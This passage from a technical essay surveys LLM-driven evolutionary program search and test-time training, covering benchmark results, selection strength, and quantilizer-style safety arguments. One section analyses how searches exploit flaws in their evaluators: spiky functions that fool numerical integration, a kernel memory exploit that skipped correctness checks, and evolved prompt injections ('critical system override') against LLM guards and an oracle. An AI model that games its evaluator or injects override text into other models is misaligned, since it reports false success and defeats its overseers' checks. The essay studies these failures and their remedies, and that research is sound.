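Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers usually train a model on many problems and then leave its parameters fixed. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover instead train the model during the search, using the evaluator's scores as rewards.

*ThetaEvolve* builds on OpenEvolve and uses open models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. In each step, the system draws 32 parent programs from its database, and the model writes 16 new versions of each, or 512 programs in total. The training method, GRPO, compares each program with the others from the same parent:

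advantage = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so it raises the average reward. Since most changes to a good program make it worse, the model could learn to return the best program unchanged. To prevent this, ThetaEvolve gives a negative reward to any program already in its database.

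Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that the average is the wrong target, because a discovery needs only one excellent answer. Their system, TTT-Discover, maximizes

J = E_s[ ln E_a[ exp(β·R(a)) ] ]

where s is the earlier solution that the model starts from, a is its answer and R(a) is the reward. When β is close to zero, this amounts to maximizing the average reward. When β is large, almost only the best answers matter.

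The system chooses β separately for each starting solution, raising it until the distribution of reweighted answers is ln 2 nats (about 0.69) away from the model's own distribution. If one of 64 answers is better than the rest, which all tie, this limit gives the best answer about 31 percent of the weight, compared with 1.6 percent under equal weighting.

TTT-Discover mainly uses gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model far larger than the one ThetaEvolve uses. One run has 50 steps of 512 answers each and costs about $500. ThetaEvolve's experiments can run on eight A100 GPUs.

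### How the proposal distribution moves

FunSearch does not train Codey during a run, so if it went back to its starting prompt late in the run, Codey would write the same kinds of programs as at the beginning. Training a model changes what it writes even for the starting prompt.

The ThetaEvolve team tested whether training had changed the model itself. They ran a new search using the smaller model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, with no further training. This model improved its programs faster than the original model and reached a better final score. Its average results were also better on problems it had not been trained on.

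In the earlier example with five improvements, if training raises the chance of each one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, all five appear together in 1 answer out of 100,000 instead of 1 out of 10 billion. A single round could then produce all five.

Training still needs the loop to produce advanced programs. *ThetaEvolve* points out that a model that always starts from the initial program almost never writes an advanced one, so it has few successes to learn from. In the paper's experiment, training with a fixed starting program did worse than running the loop without training.

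An output that is extremely rare under the original model can therefore be ordinary for the trained one. Suppose each of TTT-Discover's 50 updates moved the model to the better half of its previous distribution, a shift of ln 2 nats. The final model would then draw from the best 1 in 10¹⁵ of the original model's outputs, a total shift of about 35 nats. Real updates shift the model less than this, and TTT-Discover also reduces the credit for answers that have become much more likely than under the original model. ThetaEvolve has no such penalty, so nothing in its training pulls the model back towards the original.

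*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a compromise called Guidance-TTT. It trains only the small model that suggests high-level changes, not the larger model that writes the solutions. Each solution could then be an ordinary response to a suggestion, even as the suggestions become more specialized. Other researchers still avoid training altogether, as Bhan and colleagues did in their search for Zarankiewicz numbers.

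### Results against AlphaEvolve

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared several systems on three mathematical problems. Two are the autocorrelation problems from earlier sections. The third, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs too often.

| System | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation problem (lower) | Second autocorrelation problem (higher) |
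|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 0.380924 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 |
| AlphaEvolve, later study | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Best of 25,600 samples from gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8 billion parameters | – | 1.50681 | 0.9468 |
| TTT-Discover, 8 billion parameters | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
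| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set records on the first two problems and fell just short of AlphaEvolve on the third. Its improvement on the minimum overlap problem was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. It also matched the best known results for packing 26 and 32 circles.

The comparison with OpenEvolve is not quite fair, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of the model's answers were cut off. ThetaEvolve's result on the first autocorrelation problem is poor evidence about training methods, because it came from a run without training. ThetaEvolve also reported a bound of 1.503133 on that problem, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's, but that search started from AlphaEvolve's solution and again involved no training.

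TTT-Discover also did well outside mathematics. In a contest to write fast code for graphics chips, its best program took 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, while the best human entry took 1,371. In a second contest of this kind, it did not beat the best human entry. Its programs would have won two past AtCoder optimization contests, although in one of them it started from a program that would already have come fifth.

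### The same search without training

ThetaEvolve ran its search with and without training, three times each. The runs without training had more steps. The table gives the averages for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Problem | With training, 65 steps | Without training, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.635984 | 2.635954 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.9444 | 0.9418 |
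| Third autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.5210 | 1.5491 |
| Largest determinant of a 29×29 matrix of 1s and −1s (higher) | 0.5696 | 0.5515 |

Training helped on all four problems, but the best untrained run beat the worst trained run on each, so three runs are few to judge from. The smaller model gained more on circle packing, where its average rose from 2.099 without training to 2.350 with it. On the matrix problem, the smaller model's untrained runs did slightly better on average when they had three times as many steps.

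Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated training from the reuse of earlier solutions on the chip contest. Every version wrote the same number of programs.

| Training | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's objective | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

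Reuse alone made the best program about 2.6 times as fast. Adding training to reuse made it another 1.7 times as fast, but only with the objective that favors the best answers. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing, which agrees with ThetaEvolve's experiment. These results compare the best programs from single runs on one task, though the differences are large.

### Search inside a single answer

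The models in these experiments are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before the final answer. In TTT-Discover, one answer averages about 16,000 tokens. A model can try several approaches, find mistakes and start again, so one answer can contain much of what used to take several rounds.

The usual measure of selection strength misses selection that happens while the model reasons. Suppose a model drafts 20 independent solutions in its reasoning and reliably picks the best. Compared with writing one draft, this is best-of-20, or up to 2 nats of selection. But the model makes the choice before it outputs an answer, so the choice is already part of the proposal distribution and the measured selection is zero.

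Reasoning also weakens the case for treating a language model as a stand-in for human programmers. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that work whether or not a person would write them, so the models' typical solutions may differ from those of human programmers.

### A record for 27 circles

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, improved the packing of 27 circles in a square. The agent raised the sum of the radii from 2.685350, the record since 2011, to 2.685979, an increase of 0.023 percent.

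The agent wrote its own search program, then repeatedly tested and revised it. The program searches only for the centers of the circles, because once those are fixed, a standard method can compute the largest possible radii exactly. Gideoni and colleagues had given their models a function for this as a hint, but the agent found the approach without one.

Cognizant later ran every version of the program 50 times. The first version, which cost $2.48 to produce, could already reach the record. About $12 of further work raised the program's success rate from 10 to 14 percent, which Cognizant presents as a gain in reliability. But that is a rise from five successes to seven, which could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little evidence that the later rounds helped.

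Anyone can verify the packing by checking its coordinates with a short program. According to Cognizant, the reference site Packomania has accepted it as the record. The account of how the agent found it comes from the company.

Still, a record from 2011 may not have been very hard to beat with modern tools. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) used a general-purpose optimization program to improve the best known results for a related problem, packing 26 and 27 circles in a rectangle. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new Packomania records for between 101 and 114 circles, at a total cost of $28. Cognizant's agent matched the records for small numbers of circles but fell short for larger numbers.

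A solver can also work on sizes its author never tested. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents improved a packing program using odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99. The researchers then tested the resulting programs on even numbers, with a minute of computing time for each. The best programs matched Packomania's records for 26 and 32 circles.

### Proofs of open problems

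Proofs are a harder test because partly correct ones are difficult to score. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each system got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none.

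During each attempt, the systems could run code, call on other copies of the model, and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. They may have found arguments that they could not translate into Lean, so the scores could understate their mathematical ability.

AlphaProof Nexus had resolved a similar share, nine of 353 Erdős problems, but nobody had picked those 353 for their difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which the system clearly resolved. According to Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the problems on the new list by 29 October 2026. The result of a single $300 attempt therefore doesn't reliably indicate how long these problems will remain unsolved.

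AI companies have announced much more impressive results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents ten results from an early version of Astra, each of which solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

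Those ten results had formal proofs, but a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem. None had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on them. Bloom called them "big news". His opinion carries weight because he had publicly rejected an earlier claim by an OpenAI executive that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in published papers.

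OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed in October 2026 with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof is formal, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, which takes a long time for hundreds of papers.

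Announcements like these also don't include a success rate. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their best results. A model that solved 3 percent of problems would have to attempt about 340 to solve ten. Readers need the success rate to judge how good a typical answer from the model is, though not to judge whether a particular proof is correct.

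### Weak and strong proposers

FunSearch needed many rounds to get its best results, while Cognizant's agent reached a record with the first version of its packing program. A first attempt can now be far more powerful than anything FunSearch's model, Codey, wrote in one step, although the two problems are too different to compare directly and the packing program does much of the searching itself.

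ThetaEvolve gives a cleaner comparison, because it used the same loop with two models. Without training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 307,000 programs in each run, and its best packing of 26 circles scored 2.249. The stronger 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.63598, better than AlphaEvolve's original result, with about 33,000 programs, roughly a ninth as many.

Evidence from 2023 therefore doesn't apply unchanged to newer systems. FunSearch showed that a long series of weak proposals can add up to a strong result, but its proposals were weak because of the model it used. A newer system limited to a few rounds could still be capable of a very strong search. But more rounds can still help a strong model. On the minimum overlap problem, 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve, but in the chip contest the same number of samples produced a program almost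 four times as slow as the best human entry.

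## When candidates exploit errors in the evaluator

A search keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so it favors anything that raises a score, including mistakes in the scoring. Some candidates score high because of noise in the evaluation and would score lower if it were repeated. Others score high because of a flaw in the evaluator, and repeating the evaluation would give them the same false score.

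### Lucky scores

Suppose n candidates are equally good, and each measured score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The search picks the highest score, which belongs to the candidate with the luckiest noise. The chance that the noise exceeds z·σ falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). About one of the n candidates will be that lucky when

n · e^(−z²/2) = 1, so z = √(2 ln n)

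The winner's score is therefore too high by about σ·√(2 ln n). For n = 50 this formula gives 2.8σ, somewhat more than the exact average of 2.25σ. The overestimate in the winner's score grows slowly with n, reaching only about 4.9σ for a million candidates.

The strength of selection also limits this error. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, K nats of selection can raise its average by at most σ·√(2K). Best-of-50 applies 2.93 nats, so the limit is 2.42σ.

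Gideoni and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared methods for designing *scaffolds*, programs that answer a question through a series of calls to a language model. The questions came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Each method searched for a scaffold that did well on the 2024 problems, and the researchers then tested its best one on the 2025 problems. Independent sampling evaluated 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and ADAS, a loop built for this task, up to 90. The researchers measured every accuracy over three passes through the problems.

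The accuracy of all the winning scaffolds fell by more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 problems. Majority voting, which asks the model the same question 5 or 10 times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and beat every evolved scaffold on the 2025 problems. The 2025 problems were probably harder, which would lower every method's accuracy but doesn't explain why the evolved scaffolds lost so much more.

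Luck could explain a difference of about this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing σ to 0.5 points would take about 60 passes. Since σ shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, it should be about 2.2 points for three passes. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points too high. This check is rough because the estimate of σ comes from a majority-voting scaffold and the 50 scaffolds were not equally good.

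A second evaluation of the winners, with ten passes over the same 2024 problems, gives better evidence. Accuracies were lower than during the search, and harder problems can't explain the drop. The longer evaluation also removed independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve. In a comparison of single runs, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat independent sampling's about 49 percent of the time.

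Noisy evaluation also favors inconsistent candidates. Gideoni and colleagues imagine one scaffold that always scores 20 percent and another that scores 12 percent nine times out of ten and 100 percent otherwise. The second is usually worse, but if a search evaluates many scaffolds like it, one will soon score 100 percent and be selected.

In a loop, the evaluator runs each new program afresh, so a parent's lucky score doesn't carry over to its children. The search may waste rounds on a mediocre parent, but this kind of error doesn't build up over generations.

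### Public tests and private tests

A program can also score well because it happens to suit the evaluator's test cases better than other cases of the same kind. Running it again on the same cases won't reveal this. Later programs can inherit the advantage, because it comes from the code.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives an example based on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid, leaving exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. For n = 2025, the answer is 2,112. The prompt called for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those values, but its program gave inconsistent results for others.

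AtCoder's optimization contests guard against this by judging programs on private test cases. The loops that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded received scores only on public cases, so the researchers rescored the results on the private ones. The results covered 30 pairs of a run and a problem. They came from four loops, which were OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA (whose language model writes down lessons from earlier attempts) and EvoX (which also changes its search strategy during a run).

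Two of the four loops overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems, meaning the public score rose while the private result got worse. The table shows the change in private performance, in AtCoder rating points, for five of the ten problems. A dash means no usable result.

| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | 0 | – | +1,606 | −1,610 |
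| ahc026 | 0 | 0 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

The 30 percent figure counts large and small losses alike. EvoX's private performance fell on three problems, but only by 1, 3 and 45 points, which hardly matters. OpenEvolve's loss of 1,995 points is so large that the program may have failed outright on some private cases. However, none of EvoX's eight scored runs improved both the public and the private result, while four of ShinkaEvolve's six did.

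Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the loop did. On ahc027, for example, three of the four loops got worse. The table covers too few runs to give much evidence about which loop overfits least.

### Flaws that programs can exploit

AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments produced several false scores that came from flaws in the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this a "cheating phenomenon", though it requires no intent to cheat. If a program happens to trigger a flaw, its score rises and the loop selects it. Unlike a lucky score, the exploit is part of the code, so later programs can inherit and refine it.

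The first problem the researchers tried, the failure that led them to search mode, was about functions f for which the overlap

∫ f(x)·f(x + t) dx

stays large for every shift t between 0 and 1, compared with the square of the total size of f. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this method and got an impossibly high score.

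Numerical integration typically samples a function at a limited number of points and assumes it behaves reasonably in between. A function with very narrow spikes violates this assumption. If the sample points for one integral hit the spikes and those for the other miss them, the computed ratio can be almost arbitrarily large.

Candidates can also exploit an evaluator that checks only some points when a condition must hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.4)(x − 0.5) passes because it is zero at 0.4 and 0.5 and positive at all the other points checked, but it is negative between 0.4 and 0.5. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a function can still be negative in the narrower gaps between points.

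An evaluator's numerical tolerance can also let invalid candidates through. *math discovery at scale*, an account by one of the researchers, describes a search for polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance. The first version of the evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal, so degenerate shapes whose vertices nearly coincide could pass. If the tolerance is one millionth, four vertices within a millionth of one another count as equally far from every other vertex.

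### Language models inside the evaluator

If an evaluator relies on a language model, a program can also exploit it by manipulating the model. The same researchers saw this in two experiments in which the evolved programs could send questions to cheap language models.

In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 points for a correct answer, but lost 1 point for each value of the function it looked up and 10 points for each question it put to an "oracle", a language model given the function. The oracle had instructions to answer only simple questions and never to reveal the function. But some questions made it start its answer with the formula, and soon the best programs were those that extracted the formula fastest. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" answers. This stopped the leak, but the oracle, a cheap model, often answered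 wrongly.

The second experiment used a logic puzzle in which three doors hide $0, $100 and $110. One of three guards always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind door A. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

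Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It scored only $83 because the models playing the guards made mistakes on questions about how they would answer other questions. Clearer wording raised the score to $94. The language model writing the programs then proposed prompt injection, which means sending text that overrides another model's instructions.

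| What the question told the guard | Average prize |
|---|---|
| To answer as if it were the truthful guard | $98 |
| That a system error required it to be truthful for now | $103 |
| That a "critical system override" had suspended its personality | $110 |

The evaluator thus gave the correct solution $83 and the exploit $110. The last question would be useless against guards who followed the rules, since the liar would lie in answer to it too. Yet the search reached it by rewording a question several times, and each version scored higher than the one before.

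### Sakana AI's fast kernels

A well-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on graphics chips. Sakana AI, which later built ShinkaEvolve, reported that the kernels were often 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

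Other programmers tested the kernels and soon found that some of the claims were false. One kernel with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the standard code. Sakana AI then published a correction and apologized. It explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and said it would make the evaluator more robust and revise its results.

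A kernel can pass a correctness check without calculating anything if the right answer is still in memory. Suppose the evaluator first computes the answer with the standard code, then frees the memory that held it without erasing the contents. A kernel that requests memory may receive the same block and can return it unchanged. This takes almost no time, so a search for speed will strongly favor such a kernel over any that does the calculation.

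### Learned reward models

Many AI developers use a trained model as the evaluator. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then predicts how much people would like a new one. Its predictions contain errors, and researchers have measured what happens when best-of-n uses those predictions to select an answer.

The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place and supplied the "true" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgments, selected answers with the smaller models and checked the result against the large one. For best-of-n, the gain in the true score closely followed

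R = d·(α − β·d), where d = √KL

α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. When selection is weak, the first term dominates and the answers improve. The second term grows faster, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the smaller model's score keeps rising.

For example, if α is five times β, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With a million samples, the gain would be about 19 percent below the peak. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but the experiment measured agreement with another model, which may have its own errors.

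Later work found that the damage depends heavily on the evaluator's errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trained several reward models and scored each answer by the lowest of their predictions. A bad answer then scored well only if every model overrated it, and over-optimization under best-of-n practically disappeared. The method works only if the models make different mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that when very large errors are common enough, a policy can get an extremely high reward at a small KL divergence without being any more useful. The paper found no sign of such extreme errors in the reward models it tested.

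### Remedies

Exact arithmetic removes errors from rounding and tolerances. For the kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve's evaluator used ordinary rounded numbers to add up how much the spheres overlapped. A total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for the researchers to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. For the integration problem, they say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which have no narrow spikes for a numerical method to miss.

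When an exact calculation is impractical, an evaluator can use a cautious bound. Suppose the slope of a function is never steeper than L and the evaluator checks points a distance h apart. Every point in the range is within h/2 of a checked point, so the function's value there can be at most L·h/2 lower. If the evaluator requires a value of at least L·h/2 at every checked point, the function can't be negative anywhere in the range. This test also rejects some valid functions.

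The researchers accepted a similar loss on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's object at 1.84, but could guarantee only 1.81. The guaranteed volume was still larger than the 1.77 estimated for the best earlier candidate. They could not rely on standard geometry software because its errors accumulated over thousands of small movements.

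Formal proof checking in Lean goes further, but people still have to check the formal statement. Harder proofs may also be difficult to translate into Lean, as with the Kakeya sets. Nagda and colleagues argue that either a computer must be able to check a result's correctness on its own or an expert must certify it.

A second, slower evaluator can check the best candidates. In a problem about polynomials on a circle, AlphaEvolve's evaluator sampled a limited number of points during the search, and a later check sampled more. This catches false results before publication. But if the search has used all its rounds to improve an exploit, there may be no good result to publish.

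Repeated evaluation reduces the effect of luck but costs money. Evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, and Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of an earlier search over about 50 scaffolds at $300. Reducing σ to 0.5 points would make the evaluations more than 20 times as expensive, so that search would cost over $6,000. They recommend evaluating every scaffold cheaply first and then evaluating the top 20 percent for longer, which costs about half as much as evaluating every scaffold thoroughly. With this method and a more robust way of comparing scaffolds, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as majority voting with ten answers.

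Private tests lose their value if people use them to select results. If a team makes 50 runs and publishes the one with the best private score, the private tests have become another evaluator, and the published score is again too high by as much as 2.25σ.

### Cap sets and speed benchmarks

How much protection a search needs depends on what the evaluator has to establish. For cap sets, the check can be complete. For any two points a and b, exactly one third point completes their line, and its entries are the remainders of −(a + b) after division by 3. To check FunSearch's set of 512 points, a program confirms for all 130,816 pairs that the third point is not in the set. It must also confirm that all the points are different and that every entry is 0, 1 or 2.

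This check uses only whole numbers and covers every case, so there is no tolerance, noise or untested input to exploit. The score also matches the goal exactly. A candidate program might still interfere with an evaluator that runs alongside it, but anyone can save the list of points and check it on another computer.

A speed benchmark for kernels can't be this thorough. A kernel should give correct results on every input and run fast wherever people use it, but even one that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so a benchmark usually tests only a sample. It also needs a tolerance for small differences, because correct methods can round their results differently.

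A proof that the kernel is correct for all inputs would close these gaps. Human experts confirmed this for AlphaEvolve's faster FlashAttention code. The running time would still have to be measured, and it varies with the chip, the input and whatever else the computer is doing. If timings have a standard deviation of 2 percent, the kernel with the shortest measured time among 1,000 equally fast ones will appear about 6.5 percent faster than it is.

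## What the cases show about limiting each step

The main cases differ in almost every part of the search, including how much help people gave.

| System and task | Proposer | Samples | Rounds | Evaluator | Result | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, contest problems | Up to 41 billion parameters, trained on contest solutions | Up to about 1 million per problem | 1 | 1.5 example tests per problem on average | Average rank in the top 54.3% | Past solutions for training, example tests |
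| FunSearch, cap sets in 8 dimensions | Codey, without further training | About 1 million per run, 140 runs | About 250,000 per run | Exact count of points | 512 points (previously 496) | The program that builds the set |
| AlphaEvolve, 4×4 matrices | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Typically thousands | 15 changes in the winning lineage | Fewest multiplications, with a check for exactness | 48 multiplications (previously 49) | A starting program that used complex numbers |
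| ShinkaEvolve, 26 circles | Several language models | 150 | 150 | Sum of radii, with a check for overlaps | Slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 | Hints in the prompt |
| TTT-Discover, first autocorrelation problem | gpt-oss-120b, trained during the run | 25,600 | 50 | Bound computed from the function | 1.50287 (AlphaEvolve had 1.50317) | Problem setup and score |

AlphaEvolve's sample count is the typical figure in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, not a count for this result. FunSearch's number of rounds is based on an assumed four programs per prompt.

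The argument that mild proposals can add up to a strong search depends on whether the proposals were mild, whether the effects of selection accumulated over the rounds, and whether the results went beyond what the model would have written without the search.

### Ordinary for which prompt

The evidence that the proposals were mild is indirect, because it comes from how the systems sampled and from reruns of their prompts rather than from the probabilities the models gave to the winning programs. Like FunSearch, the two baselines of Gideoni and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability. The baselines also used a temperature of 0.8, which makes unusual outputs even rarer.

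The reruns by Pelleriti and colleagues gave more mixed results, which varied a lot between cases. For one circle-packing prompt, the new answers scored about the same as the original, so that improvement was routine. For another, the evaluator rejected half of the new answers. Some winning programs are therefore lucky samples, but a program can score in the top thousandth and still be ordinary as text.

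A proposal that is ordinary for its own prompt may be almost impossible for the starting prompt. If each of the 15 changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix program had an independent 1 in 100 chance, and no other route led to the same program, the model would produce all 15 at once from the starting prompt in 1 answer out of 10³⁰, which is about as rare as tossing 100 heads in a row.

*ThetaEvolve* describes an extreme case. If the starting program refers to a very strong solution and the instructions are simple, the new programs may change that solution only slightly. These proposals are very mild relative to their prompt, but all of them may be close to a record because the prompt already contained one.

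Limiting how unusual each proposal may be therefore doesn't make the search safe if the prompt is unsafe. The quantilizer's guarantee needs a trusted distribution, and a model that is safe with ordinary prompts may not be safe once the prompt contains a program that exploits the evaluator. Even an ordinary variation on an exploit can be more effective than the original. In the puzzle with three guards, for example, the search found its most effective prompt injection by rewording earlier ones.

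### Strong searches inside mild proposals

The claim that every step is mild is hardest to defend for AlphaEvolve's search mode, where each proposal is itself a search routine. If a routine returned the best of a million random candidates, it would apply up to 12.8 nats of selection. This selection would not affect the probability of the routine's text. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls the search mode a new form of recursion, because AlphaEvolve is optimizing an optimization process.

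Such a proposal is mild as text, since a programmer might well write a similar routine, but its behavior when run is not. This resembles a warning on the Alignment Forum that a system that accepts any good-enough plan may build a maximizer. The comparison is an inference, because the AlphaEvolve researchers discuss search mode only as a way to search faster.

Search mode is strong evidence against relying on limits on text, because one mild proposal can start a powerful search. It is weaker evidence that many mild steps add up to a strong result, because a single step may account for most of the improvement.

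### How much selection builds up

In theory, a hundred rounds of best-of-10 can reach 140 nats. The runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded probably fell far short of that, because their winning programs had few ancestors. The table shows the largest possible selection, calculated by assuming that a run divides 100 programs equally among the steps of a typical lineage.

| Search | Steps | Programs per step | Largest possible selection | Size of a single round with the same limit |
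|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 100 | 3.6 nats | 100 |
| Typical contest run | 4 | 25 | 9.0 nats | About 23,000 |
| Typical mathematical run | 6 | About 17 | 11.2 nats | About 200,000 |

By this measure, six short steps can therefore apply as much selection as one round with about 2,000 times as many programs. The six steps allow 11.2 nats, which is still less than the 12.8 nats that AlphaCode's million samples allow.

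Rounds without selection achieve little. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. The programs controlled an agent on a grid with simple commands such as "turn left". In 87 percent of these chains of changes, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Each of those chains therefore produced at most about 20 new structures, and many ended up switching between a few programs.

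Random changes from ordinary genetic programming did not converge similarly. The language model seems to pull programs towards familiar forms, so even a long series of its edits can stay near those forms unless selection favours other programs. However, the prompts gave the models no goal or score, and the programming language had only a few commands, so real systems could drift further even without selection.

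*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares a loop with plain prompting on programs that share out a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, with the same model and evaluator. The loop generated 16 programs, then proposed four changes in each of 12 rounds. Plain prompting gained little after its first few programs, while every version of the loop kept improving. If each round passed on its best program, the loop could apply up to 9.5 nats of selection, compared with 3.2 for choosing the best of 64.

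Other lineages also improved over a few steps. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents looked for better ways to train language models by reinforcement learning. The best score rose from 47.8 for the starting method to 49.9 after one step, 50.9 after three and 52.5 after four. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), a search for cheap ways to send data between cloud servers improved on the best of its four initial programs by 22 percent. Four programs are a weak baseline, though, and a few hundred samples from the starting prompt might have produced an equally good program.

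Gains shrink as a run goes on. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) reports that most of the improvement came in the first five of 100 iterations in every planning domain. Yet in all but one domain, the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later. In *EVIL* (2026), which evolves programs that make predictions from time series, a run of 800 iterations set 21 new best scores on the data used for selection. The final program, about 400 lines long, was not noticeably better on the test data than programs from 100-iteration runs.

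Successful searches often progress through small gains. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models through the same loop on eight tasks, including finding short routes through 60 cities. How often a model improved on the best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability before the search did. The novelty of its proposals explained almost none of the variation. The best models searched closer and closer to good solutions and improved them often.

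These results support only a modest version of the claim that selection accumulates. They show useful gains over a few steps and frequent small improvements within a run, but they don't show that real searches apply close to the 140 nats the theory allows.

### Three kinds of novelty

A result can lie beyond a model's training in three very different ways. It may be absent from the training data, improbable under the model, or impossible for the model to write.

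Absence from the training data is the easiest to establish. No one had recorded a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions before FunSearch found one. Gideoni and colleagues' baselines also can't have matched AlphaEvolve by reproducing its solutions from training data. They used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended in January 2025, months before Google published AlphaEvolve's results.

But a program's absence from the training data proves little about the search that found it, since almost any long program is new as an exact string. Computers can also find unknown objects without a language model. Dean and Naibo compare FunSearch with a SAT solver that settled a question about Pythagorean triples in 2016. The solver had not learned from human writing, so it had no training distribution to go beyond.

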